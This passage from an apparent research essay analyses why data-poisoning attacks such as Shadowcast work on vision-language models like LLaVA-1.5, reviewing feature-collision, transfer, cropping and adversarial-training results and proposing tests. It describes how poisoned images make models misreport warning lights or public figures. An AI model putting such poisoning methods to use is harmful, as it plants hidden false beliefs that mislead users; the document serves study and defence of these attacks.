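|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional (ConvNeXt-B) | 0.2 | 89.0 | 4.0 | 89.2 |
| CLIP, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.2 | 88.4 | 5.6 | 93.5 |
| DINO, vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 2.8 | 77.1 | 10.2 | 82.5 |

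Perturbing an image toward the embeddings of a few images of a class thus usually brings it near the embeddings of other images in that class. This may be why *Shadowcast*'s poisons also affect check-engine photographs other than the ones they imitate. The task is easier than Xu and colleagues' in one respect, because the attack aims at the average direction of 16 embeddings instead of at one image.

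Training on captions can't be necessary for this kind of attack, because small perturbations also moved the embeddings of DINO, which was trained without captions. DINO's embeddings were somewhat harder to move than CLIP's. The two vision transformers have the same architecture but differ in both training data and objective, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

These figures identify each perturbed embedding's nearest neighbour but not the remaining distance to it, and the perturbed embeddings probably keep some trace of their origin. Croce and colleagues also attacked a filter for explicit images, a small classifier that takes embeddings from a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, as input. An attack at 8/255 that targeted only the embedding reduced the share of explicit photographs the filter detected from 99.6% to 28.2%, and one that also targeted the classifier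 reduced it to zero. Some of the information that distinguishes explicit images from others must therefore have survived the first attack. The language model in *Shadowcast* is also trained on embeddings, and it could use similar traces to tell poisons from genuine images of the target concept.

### Whether other encoders move too

Zhang and colleagues tested how well perturbations transfer between four encoders at 16/255, again using texts as targets. The table shows the percentage of images that the second encoder assigned to the attacker's class.

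| Encoder used for the attack | ImageBind | CLIP vision transformer | AudioCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 100 | | 1 | 0 |
| AudioCLIP | 0 | 0 | | 92 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 88 | |

Perturbations transferred almost perfectly between encoders with the same architecture, but almost never to a different architecture. However, the encoders with the same architecture also had related weights, because ImageBind's image encoder started from a CLIP vision transformer and AudioCLIP's from a CLIP ResNet-50. The high transfer rates could therefore simply reflect the weights these networks still have in common. This would explain why the attack transferred to the AudioCLIP in the table, a partly trained version that remained close to CLIP, but not to the fully trained version.

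A single perturbation made with both CLIP encoders succeeded on ImageBind 100% of the time and on AudioCLIP 90% of the time. The perturbation could contain a separate pattern for each of the two architectures, so this result doesn't show that they respond to the same one. Waseda and colleagues had already shown, in an experiment with two classifiers, that one small perturbation can contain more than one pattern.

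Zhang and colleagues also tested their perturbations on Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon whose design is not public. Only 3% transferred directly. When they adjusted the perturbations further using Titan's outputs, 42% worked, which shows that Titan is vulnerable but does not measure transfer.

Perturbations made for ImageBind at 16/255 had little effect on a supervised vision transformer classifier. It still classified 77% of the perturbed photographs correctly, compared with 85% of the originals, and never predicted the attacker's class. Springer and colleagues had found almost no transfer in the other direction, from a supervised classifier to CLIP.

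Croce and colleagues' results suggest that the patterns are specific to an encoder even when there is almost no limit on the perturbation. They started from a grey image and changed it so that its CLIP embedding matched a photograph's. The resulting images looked like noise to people. Across 100 photographs, the average similarity between each photograph and its matched image was 0.99 in CLIP but 0.07 in DINO, so a near-perfect collision in CLIP can leave two images almost unrelated in another good encoder. The networks differ in architecture, training data and objective, and the result doesn't identify which of these matters.

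This weakens the claim that a collision in CLIP must contain patterns useful to any image model, but it doesn't show that the patterns are useless. CLIP could have learned them because they help predict captions, which DINO isn't trained to do.

### Random noise and false stability

Perturbations well below *Shadowcast*'s budget can destroy nearly all of CLIP's classification accuracy. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, its success at matching images to class names, on 16 datasets. The average fell from 61.5% to 2.7% under a gradient-based attack of 1/255 and to 0.09% at 4/255. Random noise of up to 4/255 left the average at 61.6%.

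Xing and colleagues then added random noise n to images that the attack had already changed. They measured the relative shift

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

The attacked images' embeddings moved less than those of ordinary photographs under noise of 1/255 or 4/255, but their shift rose disproportionately under much stronger noise. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and picture the image as trapped in a small region that the attack led it to.

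Their explanation is that an attacked image lies where the encoder responds very strongly in the direction of the attack, and random noise rarely points that way. This doesn't account for the result. If sᵢ are the factors by which the encoder amplifies different pixel patterns, and the noise at each pixel has variance σ², small random noise moves the embedding by an average squared distance of

σ² Σ sᵢ²

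A large factor in the attack's direction can only add to this sum. An unusually small shift therefore means that the encoder is less sensitive overall around the attacked image, or that the attack increased the embedding's length, which is the denominator of τ. Lower sensitivity would match the flat regions that Walter and colleagues found around attacked images in classifiers.

False stability is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attacks rely on very narrow flaws. If they did, a little random noise should move the image away from the flaw and restore the correct answer. But adding noise of up to 4/255 to images attacked at 1/255 raised accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.9%.

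Flips and crops had more effect. When Xing and colleagues averaged CLIP's output over nine flipped or cropped views, accuracy rose to 33.3% under the attack of 1/255, about half the level for ordinary images. Under an attack of 4/255, it was only 7.8%. Crawford and colleagues had found a similar pattern in small classifiers, where bugs that flips and crops can undo are common at 1/255 and rare under larger attacks. A simpler explanation for the CLIP result could be that a larger attack pushes an image so far past the decision boundary that a crop can't bring it back.

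These attacks only had to make CLIP's answer wrong, so they could end wherever the encoder was easiest to fool. A poison has to reach the embedding of a chosen photograph, and it may not end in an equally flat region. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily perturbations move CLIP embeddings away from the correct ones than of how stable a poison would be.

### Training CLIP to resist perturbations

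Further training can make CLIP's embeddings harder to move while leaving the architecture unchanged. This tests some explanations of why they move in the first place. Croce and colleagues used two methods. The first, FARE, adjusts the image encoder φ to minimise the average of

max ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ_orig is the encoder before this training. The new encoder has to give the perturbed image the same embedding that φ_orig gave the unperturbed one. The second method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed images with the names of their classes.

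Croce and colleagues applied both methods to ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. They then tested the encoders on NIGHTS, a set of image triplets for which people had judged which of two images was more similar to a third. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the encoder agreed with people, before and after an attack of 4/255 on the third image.

| Encoder | Original | Original, attacked | FARE | FARE, attacked | TeCoA | TeCoA, attacked |
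|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 71.8 | 91.0 | 79.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 71.5 | 91.9 | 79.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 65.4 | 89.1 | 74.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 74.3 | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 1.1 | 90.9 | 72.2 | | |

The gain in robustness doesn't seem to come from the attack missing perturbations that would have worked. For the ConvNeXt with FARE, running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 100 didn't lower the 74.3%, and a gradient-free attack found no additional successful perturbations.

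The larger ViT-L/14 was no harder to attack than the smaller encoders, but the perturbation budget reduced every original CLIP encoder's accuracy to zero, which would hide any difference between them. ViT-L/14 was also trained on different data from the other CLIP models. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that FARE remains effective for two still larger encoders, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14.

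FARE training also makes it harder to move an image towards a chosen class. In Croce and colleagues' sorting task, attacks of 8/255, twice the size used in training, made the original ConvNeXt classify 89.0% of explicit photographs as ordinary, but only 18.6% after FARE. Attacks in the other direction succeeded on 89.2% of ordinary photographs before FARE and 34.2% after.

The trained encoder has the same input and embedding sizes as the original, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain why the original's embeddings were so easy to move.

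### Removing brittle features or smoothing the encoder

Croce and colleagues hypothesise that the training suppresses non-robust features, which carry little meaning for people, and so emphasises robust ones. A simpler possibility is that the encoder becomes smoother and responds less to all small changes, whether or not they correspond to predictive patterns.

The training must have changed the relative importance of different patterns, not just smoothed the encoder uniformly, because it improved the encoder's agreement with people on unperturbed images. If every distance between embeddings had shrunk by the same proportion, the encoder would have chosen the same image in each NIGHTS triplet as before.

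Croce and colleagues also altered a grey image until its embedding in the FARE encoder matched a photograph's. The result was a recognisable version of the photograph instead of noise. Images made this way had an average similarity of 0.43 to the original photographs when measured with DINO, compared with 0.07 for those made with the original CLIP. The retrained encoder therefore relies more on patterns that both people and another network recognise.

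But none of this shows that the suppressed patterns were predictive. People barely notice fine detail, so an encoder that ignored it would agree with them more often even if the detail had been meaningless. Agreement with people also doesn't imply robustness. When Croce and colleagues trained the original ConvNeXt on the human judgements themselves, without attacks, its agreement rose to 95.4%, about the same as the FARE version's 95.3% after the same training. Under attack, the original's agreement fell to 0.0% and the FARE version's to 85.6%.

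Xing and colleagues see a greater downside to adversarial training than Croce and colleagues do. They report that it reduces CLIP's response to random noise by orders of magnitude. They think this is the main source of the trained model's robustness, but that the encoder also becomes less expressive. Their measurements on 16 datasets include, as a control, a version of CLIP trained further on ordinary images from TinyImageNet, the same collection used for the adversarial training.

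| Further training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary images | 55.8 | 2.9 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 20.0 |
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 26.5 |

Ordinary training also made the encoder somewhat less sensitive to random noise but hardly more robust, so modest smoothing is not enough. It accounts for part of the loss of accuracy, presumably because CLIP adapts to the new images and loses some of what it had learned. TeCoA lowers accuracy by another 15.5 points, as the non-robust-features account predicts if the training makes CLIP stop using useful patterns. But CLIP could also have lost useful detail merely because that detail was hard to separate from meaningless noise.

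An embedding's response to random noise can't show whether the brittle features it amplifies predict the class. In the two-coordinate Gaussian example, adversarial training reduces the embedding's amplification of the brittle coordinate from a factor of 20 to about 2.9, and the average response to random noise falls to less than a sixth of its original size. The brittle coordinate in that example predicts the class, but the same training would also reduce the amplification of one that predicted nothing.

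Adversarial training therefore supports part of the explanation. It shows that CLIP's embeddings are easy to move because of patterns that training can suppress, and that people rely on those patterns much less than CLIP does. Showing that these patterns help predict captions would require adapting Ilyas and colleagues' training experiments to CLIP.

### From a single embedding to a grid

The measurements above use one summary vector for each image. LLaVA-1.5 uses a grid of 576 vectors, and a perturbation that matches the summary vector may leave many of these far from the target's. Attacks on ImageBind or on CLIP's nearest neighbours therefore don't measure how far a perturbed image remains from its target in the vectors LLaVA uses.

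Indirect evidence suggests that the summary vector and the grid move together. FARE trains only the summary vector to stay steady, yet Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that encoders trained this way can replace the original encoder in large multimodal models and make them more robust, with little loss of ordinary performance. If those models read the grid, as LLaVA does, then steadying the summary vector must also have steadied much of the grid. But very different grids can produce the same summary vector, so moving the summary vector to match a target's would not necessarily make all 576 grid vectors match too.

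## What poisoning experiments say about the cause

Poisoning experiments on LLaVA-1.5 test collisions on the full grid of vectors that its language model takes as input. They can also help distinguish non-robust features from adversarial bugs as the cause, because the two explanations differ on when a poison should work.

### Three predictions

If a collision uses patterns that many encoders learn from photographs, a poison made with one encoder should also work on a model that uses another. It should survive random crops and similar changes to the training images, because a network that has learned a useful pattern can usually recognise it in a slightly altered picture. It should also affect photographs of the target concept that the attacker never used, because photographs of that concept share the patterns. On the simplest view, a collision that exploits a flaw in one encoder's weights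 should do none of these things.

The effect on unseen photographs is a weak test of the cause when the encoder is frozen. Suppose a flaw gives a low-fuel light exactly the same embedding as one check-engine photograph. Other check-engine photographs already have embeddings close to that one, so the trained model will get them wrong too, even if the perturbation contains no pattern typical of check-engine lights. Transfer to other encoders is a better test if the encoders are different enough. Checking whether the poison survives cropping is also useful, because Crawford and colleagues found that random changes to an image undid most of the bugs in a small classifier but few ordinary attacks.

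### Frozen and retrained classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues succeeded on all 1,099 targets with a frozen encoder, using one poison for each. The poisoned classifiers gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, but their overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The attack still succeeded every time even when pixel values could change by at most 2 steps in 255, a quarter of the limit in *Shadowcast*.

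These results show that collisions are easy to make but provide little evidence about why. Shafahi and colleagues made the poison with the same encoder that the classifier used, and they measured success only on the photograph that the poison imitated. A poison that exploited an adversarial bug would have passed this test as easily as one that relied on a useful feature.

The experiments on retraining a whole network are harder to interpret. A single poison failed, as expected given that its embedding returned to the base class. Fifty poisons, each blended with a copy of the target at 30% opacity, made the network call a bird a dog in about 60% of trials. When the attack tried to make the network call an airplane a frog, it succeeded 53% of the time on randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the time on those the network had been least sure about.

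Shafahi and colleagues then removed one part of the attack at a time, using a single airplane image as the target. The attack failed without the faint copy of the airplane blended into the poisons, without the small perturbation found by searching for a collision, and when all the poisons came from the same base image. So in that case, neither the faint copy nor the perturbation was enough alone.

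A possible explanation is that a network can stop using a brittle pattern once the labels contradict it, but can't so easily ignore visible content it needs to recognise airplanes. That would fit non-robust features, and also bugs, because retraining could repair a flaw but not remove the blended copy. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in their review *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, conclude that updating the encoder removes the collision and makes the attack fail. The blended poisons are a partial exception, but with them the class boundary hardly moves, and retraining instead pulls the target's embedding in among those of the base class.

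### From one embedding space to another

In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested feature-collision poisons on networks that were not used to make them. They point out that two images can be close in one network's embedding space and far apart in another's. They still expected some transfer, because earlier work had found that the same perturbations can often fool different networks trained on the same data.

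To avoid relying on one network's quirks, they made each poison p collide with its target t in 18 networks at once, by minimising the sum over the networks of

‖Fᵢ(p) − Fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖Fᵢ(t)‖²

where Fᵢ is the embedding in network i. The divisor stops networks with large outputs from dominating the sum. Five pictures of ships imitated one picture of a frog, and Zhu and colleagues repeated this for 50 frogs. They then trained the last layer of eight other networks on a small set that included the poisons. Six of the eight had the same architectures as the networks used to make the poisons, but different random starting weights.

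The collisions succeeded for at most half of the frogs on each of the eight networks. This was despite a large perturbation limit of 0.1 per pixel value (about 25/255 if the values run from 0 to 1) and networks that were all trained on the same images. The result limits what shared features can explain, and it fits Springer and colleagues' suggestion that a collision needs more shared features than a wrong label does.

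When poisons had to collide with the target in many networks, recognisable parts of the target often appeared in their perturbations. A photograph of a hook acquired the tail of the fish it was imitating, and another acquired almost the whole fish. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds or thousands of numbers that each poison has to match. The pattern also suggests that the content many networks have in common is largely visible. Crawford and colleagues saw something similar when they matched embeddings in an adversarially trained network.

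Zhu and colleagues proposed a less demanding condition, in which the poisons surround the target in embedding space. They prove that every linear classifier that gives all the poisons p₁ to p_k one label must give the target that label too if, and only if,

F(t) = Σ cⱼF(pⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

For example, if two poisons lie at −3 and 3 on a line and the target lies at 0, no single boundary point can put both poisons on one side and the target on the other. The two poisons together therefore determine the target's label, even though neither is close to it.

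Poisons made this way succeeded about half the time or more on most of the networks. They still transferred when the attacked networks shared no training images with the networks used to make the poisons. The networks must therefore have learned something in common from similar kinds of images rather than from particular ones, which supports the non-robust features explanation. However, poisons designed around only the last layer's embedding almost always failed when all of the attacked networks' layers were retrained.

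*Shadowcast* uses dozens of poisons that imitate different check-engine photographs. The embedding of an ordinary check-engine photograph could lie roughly between the poisons' embeddings even if no poison matched its own target well. The theorem doesn't apply directly to LLaVA's language model, which isn't a linear classifier. Even so, a high success rate doesn't prove that the individual collisions were nearly complete.

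### How well Shadowcast's poisons pass

Xu and colleagues tested each poisoned model on 200 photographs of the target concept that they hadn't used to make poisons. In two of their four tasks, an answer counted as a success if it named the wrong concept and didn't name the right one. Adding 30 poisons to the 3,500 clean pairs gave a success rate of over 60%. With 50 poisons, the rate was over 95% for photographs of Donald Trump, which the poisons were meant to make the model call Joe Biden, and over 80% for the warning lights.

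In the other two tasks, on food and video games, a language model classified whether each answer supported the attacker's message, and it agreed with human judgements 99% of the time. The video-game task is less informative because a model trained on clean data already described the games as good for physical health for about half of the photographs.

These errors could also arise without feature collisions, because the poisons add many examples of low-fuel lights. A model that has just been trained on 50 captions about low fuel might give that answer more often for any warning light. Comparing the poisoned model with one trained only on clean data doesn't separate this effect from that of the collisions. A better control would add the same photographs and captions without the perturbations. Extra captions about Biden seem unlikely to account for a 95% error rate on photographs of Trump,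 but they could account for part of a smaller effect, such as the one in the transfer experiments.

In those experiments, poisons made with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 became more successful as their number increased, in every case except the food task with MiniGPT-v2. Poisons made with LLaVA-1.5 also worked on MiniGPT-v2, though less well than those made with MiniGPT-v2 itself.

Xu and colleagues say that the three models have different vision encoders, but this difference matters less if the encoders were trained in similar ways. Vision-language models of that generation usually took their encoders from CLIP or a similarly trained model, and such encoders could share patterns that other image models lack. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations, for instance, transferred mainly between encoders with related weights.

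The transfer therefore counts against flaws in a single set of weights as the cause, but it doesn't show that the poisons contain patterns any good encoder would learn. A stronger test would use a vision-language model whose encoder was trained on images alone, without using CLIP.

The poisons also remained effective in all four tasks when Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on randomly resized and cropped images, even though the poisons were made without allowing for these changes. When the team instead compressed every training image with JPEG, which discards some fine detail, the poisons remained effective in three of the four tasks.

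This is hard to explain if each collision depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. But the test is less strict than it sounds, because the model made only one pass through its training data and so trained on a single random crop of each poison. With up to 200 poisons in the data, the attack could succeed even if many of them no longer matched the target's embedding after cropping. Measuring the embeddings of the cropped poisons would show how many still matched.

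A more recent comparison had a very different outcome. Jian and Yang used feature collision as a baseline when preference-tuning Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded in their three tasks.

| Change to the images | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Random perturbation | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
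| Feature collision | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Collision had a modest effect in the first task and almost none in the others. The embeddings may still have matched. Preference tuning rewards a model for favouring one answer over another to the same image, so what it learns from a collided image may differ from what it learns from a caption. The newer encoder might also be harder to attack. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the remaining distance between each poison's embedding and its target's would.

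### From wrong labels to right ones

The strongest link between non-robust features and clean-label poisoning is an argument by Nakkiran. It starts from Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-label experiment, in which perturbed images of airplanes had the label "automobile" and a new classifier trained on such images got 43.7% of ordinary images right.

The names of the classes make no difference to training. So one can rename every label to the one before it, without changing any image:

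1. The perturbed airplane, formerly labelled "automobile", is now labelled "airplane". Every training image has its correct label.
2. The classifier learns exactly what it learned before, except that its answers have new names.
3. An ordinary automobile that it used to call "automobile" it now calls "airplane".

The classifier therefore labels 43.7% of ordinary images as the previous class, for example cats as birds and dogs as deer, although every training image looked normal and had the right label. This figure follows by symmetry from Ilyas and colleagues' result, and Nakkiran didn't run a separate poisoning experiment to get it.

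The same symmetry predicts the poisoned classifier's accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues' classifier gave 16.2% of ordinary images the label of the next class. After the renaming, those labels are correct, so accuracy should be 16.2%. Nakkiran's own fixed-label run at 8/255 implies an accuracy of 40.4%, which would make the attack much weaker.

Fowl and colleagues tried this kind of poisoning two years later and found a stronger effect than either figure suggests. They perturbed images from each class towards another class by up to 8/255 and kept the correct labels. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images classified only 7.25% of ordinary images correctly. They ran 250 steps of PGD per image, while Nakkiran ran ten, and this may explain part of the difference.

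The results support all three predictions. The perturbations were made with one ResNet-18, but accuracy was between 6.2% and 7.3% for new networks of five different architectures. It was still only 6.55% when random noise was added during training and 11.94% when the images were smoothed. The errors also appeared on ordinary test images. This is evidence for features here because the new networks learned from scratch, so no frozen encoder had already placed the poisons near the target class. The networks must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs of that class.

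Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.01%, as expected if the harm came from non-robust features, which such training discourages. However, these poisons differ from feature collisions because Fowl and colleagues targeted a class label rather than the embedding of a chosen image, and they perturbed the whole training set. Their results show that non-robust features can poison a classifier but leave open whether *Shadowcast* works the same way.

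### Poisoning without a collision

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) showed in *MetaPoison* that a clean-label poison doesn't need a collision. Their method adjusts the poisons to reduce the loss for the attacker's chosen label on the target image after a network has trained on them. Simulating all of training would be impractical, so the method simulates two training steps and averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training. Poisons made with only one network tended to fit that network's current weights and fail on new networks, much as we would expect if they exploited a bug specific to that network.

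When Huang and colleagues retrained an already trained network, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a 100% success rate. Under the same conditions, collision poisons failed unless they contained a blended copy of the target. Huang and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in one successful attack. Training had moved the target's embedding across the boundary into the poisons' class, though the poisons weren't near the target or even among the other images of the target's class.

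The difference was larger when networks were trained from scratch. With 1% of the training images poisoned, a ResNet20 classified the target bird as a dog in 72% of trials, while collision poisons never succeeded. The poisons made with the ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on other architectures. Random crops and flips during training reduced the success of such poisons only somewhat.

So a poison can transfer and survive cropping without any collision. These properties may reveal something about the patterns in a perturbation, but they don't show how the poison affects training. Huang and colleagues suggest the mechanism probably has no simple interpretation. The mechanism could involve non-robust features if the network learns to link a faint pattern in the dog images with the label "dog" and the image of the target bird happens to contain the same pattern. Their experiments don't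 test this.

LLaVA-1.5's encoder is frozen, so training can't move the target's embedding. This makes some degree of collision a much more plausible explanation for *Shadowcast* than for *MetaPoison*, though the language model could still respond to a partial match.

### A direct test on CLIP

None of these poisoning experiments trained a new CLIP-style encoder on collided images or measured how well collisions transfer across several separately trained encoders. Both tests would provide direct evidence about the cause.

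Crawford and colleagues' ensemble measure doesn't apply directly to encoders, but remaining distance could take its place. For a poison x_p made from a base image x_d to imitate a target x_o, the remaining distance in another encoder G is

‖G(x_p) − G(x_o)‖ / ‖G(x_d) − G(x_o)‖

All three images pass through the same encoder, so it doesn't matter that the coordinates of different encoders don't correspond. The table uses invented numbers to show how one might read the results.

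| Encoder used for the poison | Copies trained separately on the same data | Encoder trained without captions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Flaw in one set of weights |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Patterns that depend on the training data or method |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Patterns that many encoders share |

Real results would probably fall between these cases. If the remaining distance were 0.3 in the first encoder and 0.65 in the copies, the perturbation would have closed 70% of the gap in the first encoder and 35% in the copies, so roughly half of the collision would carry over. Random perturbations of the same size would provide a baseline.

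A pattern could still be predictive even if only one encoder had learned it, so this measurement wouldn't be enough. The other experiment would adapt the fixed-label test to captions:

1. Put a large number of concepts in a fixed order, and perturb photographs of each one by at most 8/255 so that their CLIP embeddings collide with those of the next.
2. Pair each perturbed photograph with a caption describing the next concept. A low-fuel light with the embedding of a check-engine light would get a caption about check-engine lights.
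3. Train a new encoder from scratch on these pairs, and test whether it matches ordinary photographs with their true captions.

A fixed order is needed to prevent the leakage that Goh identified. An encoder that relied on visible content would then match an ordinary low-fuel light with a caption about check-engine lights. Only an encoder that had learned from the perturbations could match ordinary check-engine lights with their true captions more often than chance.

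A control based on Nakkiran's method would use a second training set of collisions chosen to work in one encoder but not in its separately trained copies. If the new encoder learned from ordinary collisions but not from these, the difference would come from what the perturbations contain rather than from the training procedure.

Training at CLIP's full scale would take a lot of compute, but a smaller encoder and a few hundred concepts might be enough for a first result. To use even less compute, one could freeze an unrelated encoder and train only a linear classifier on its embeddings of the collided images. That would show whether the unrelated encoder already responds to the patterns, but not whether a new encoder would learn them.
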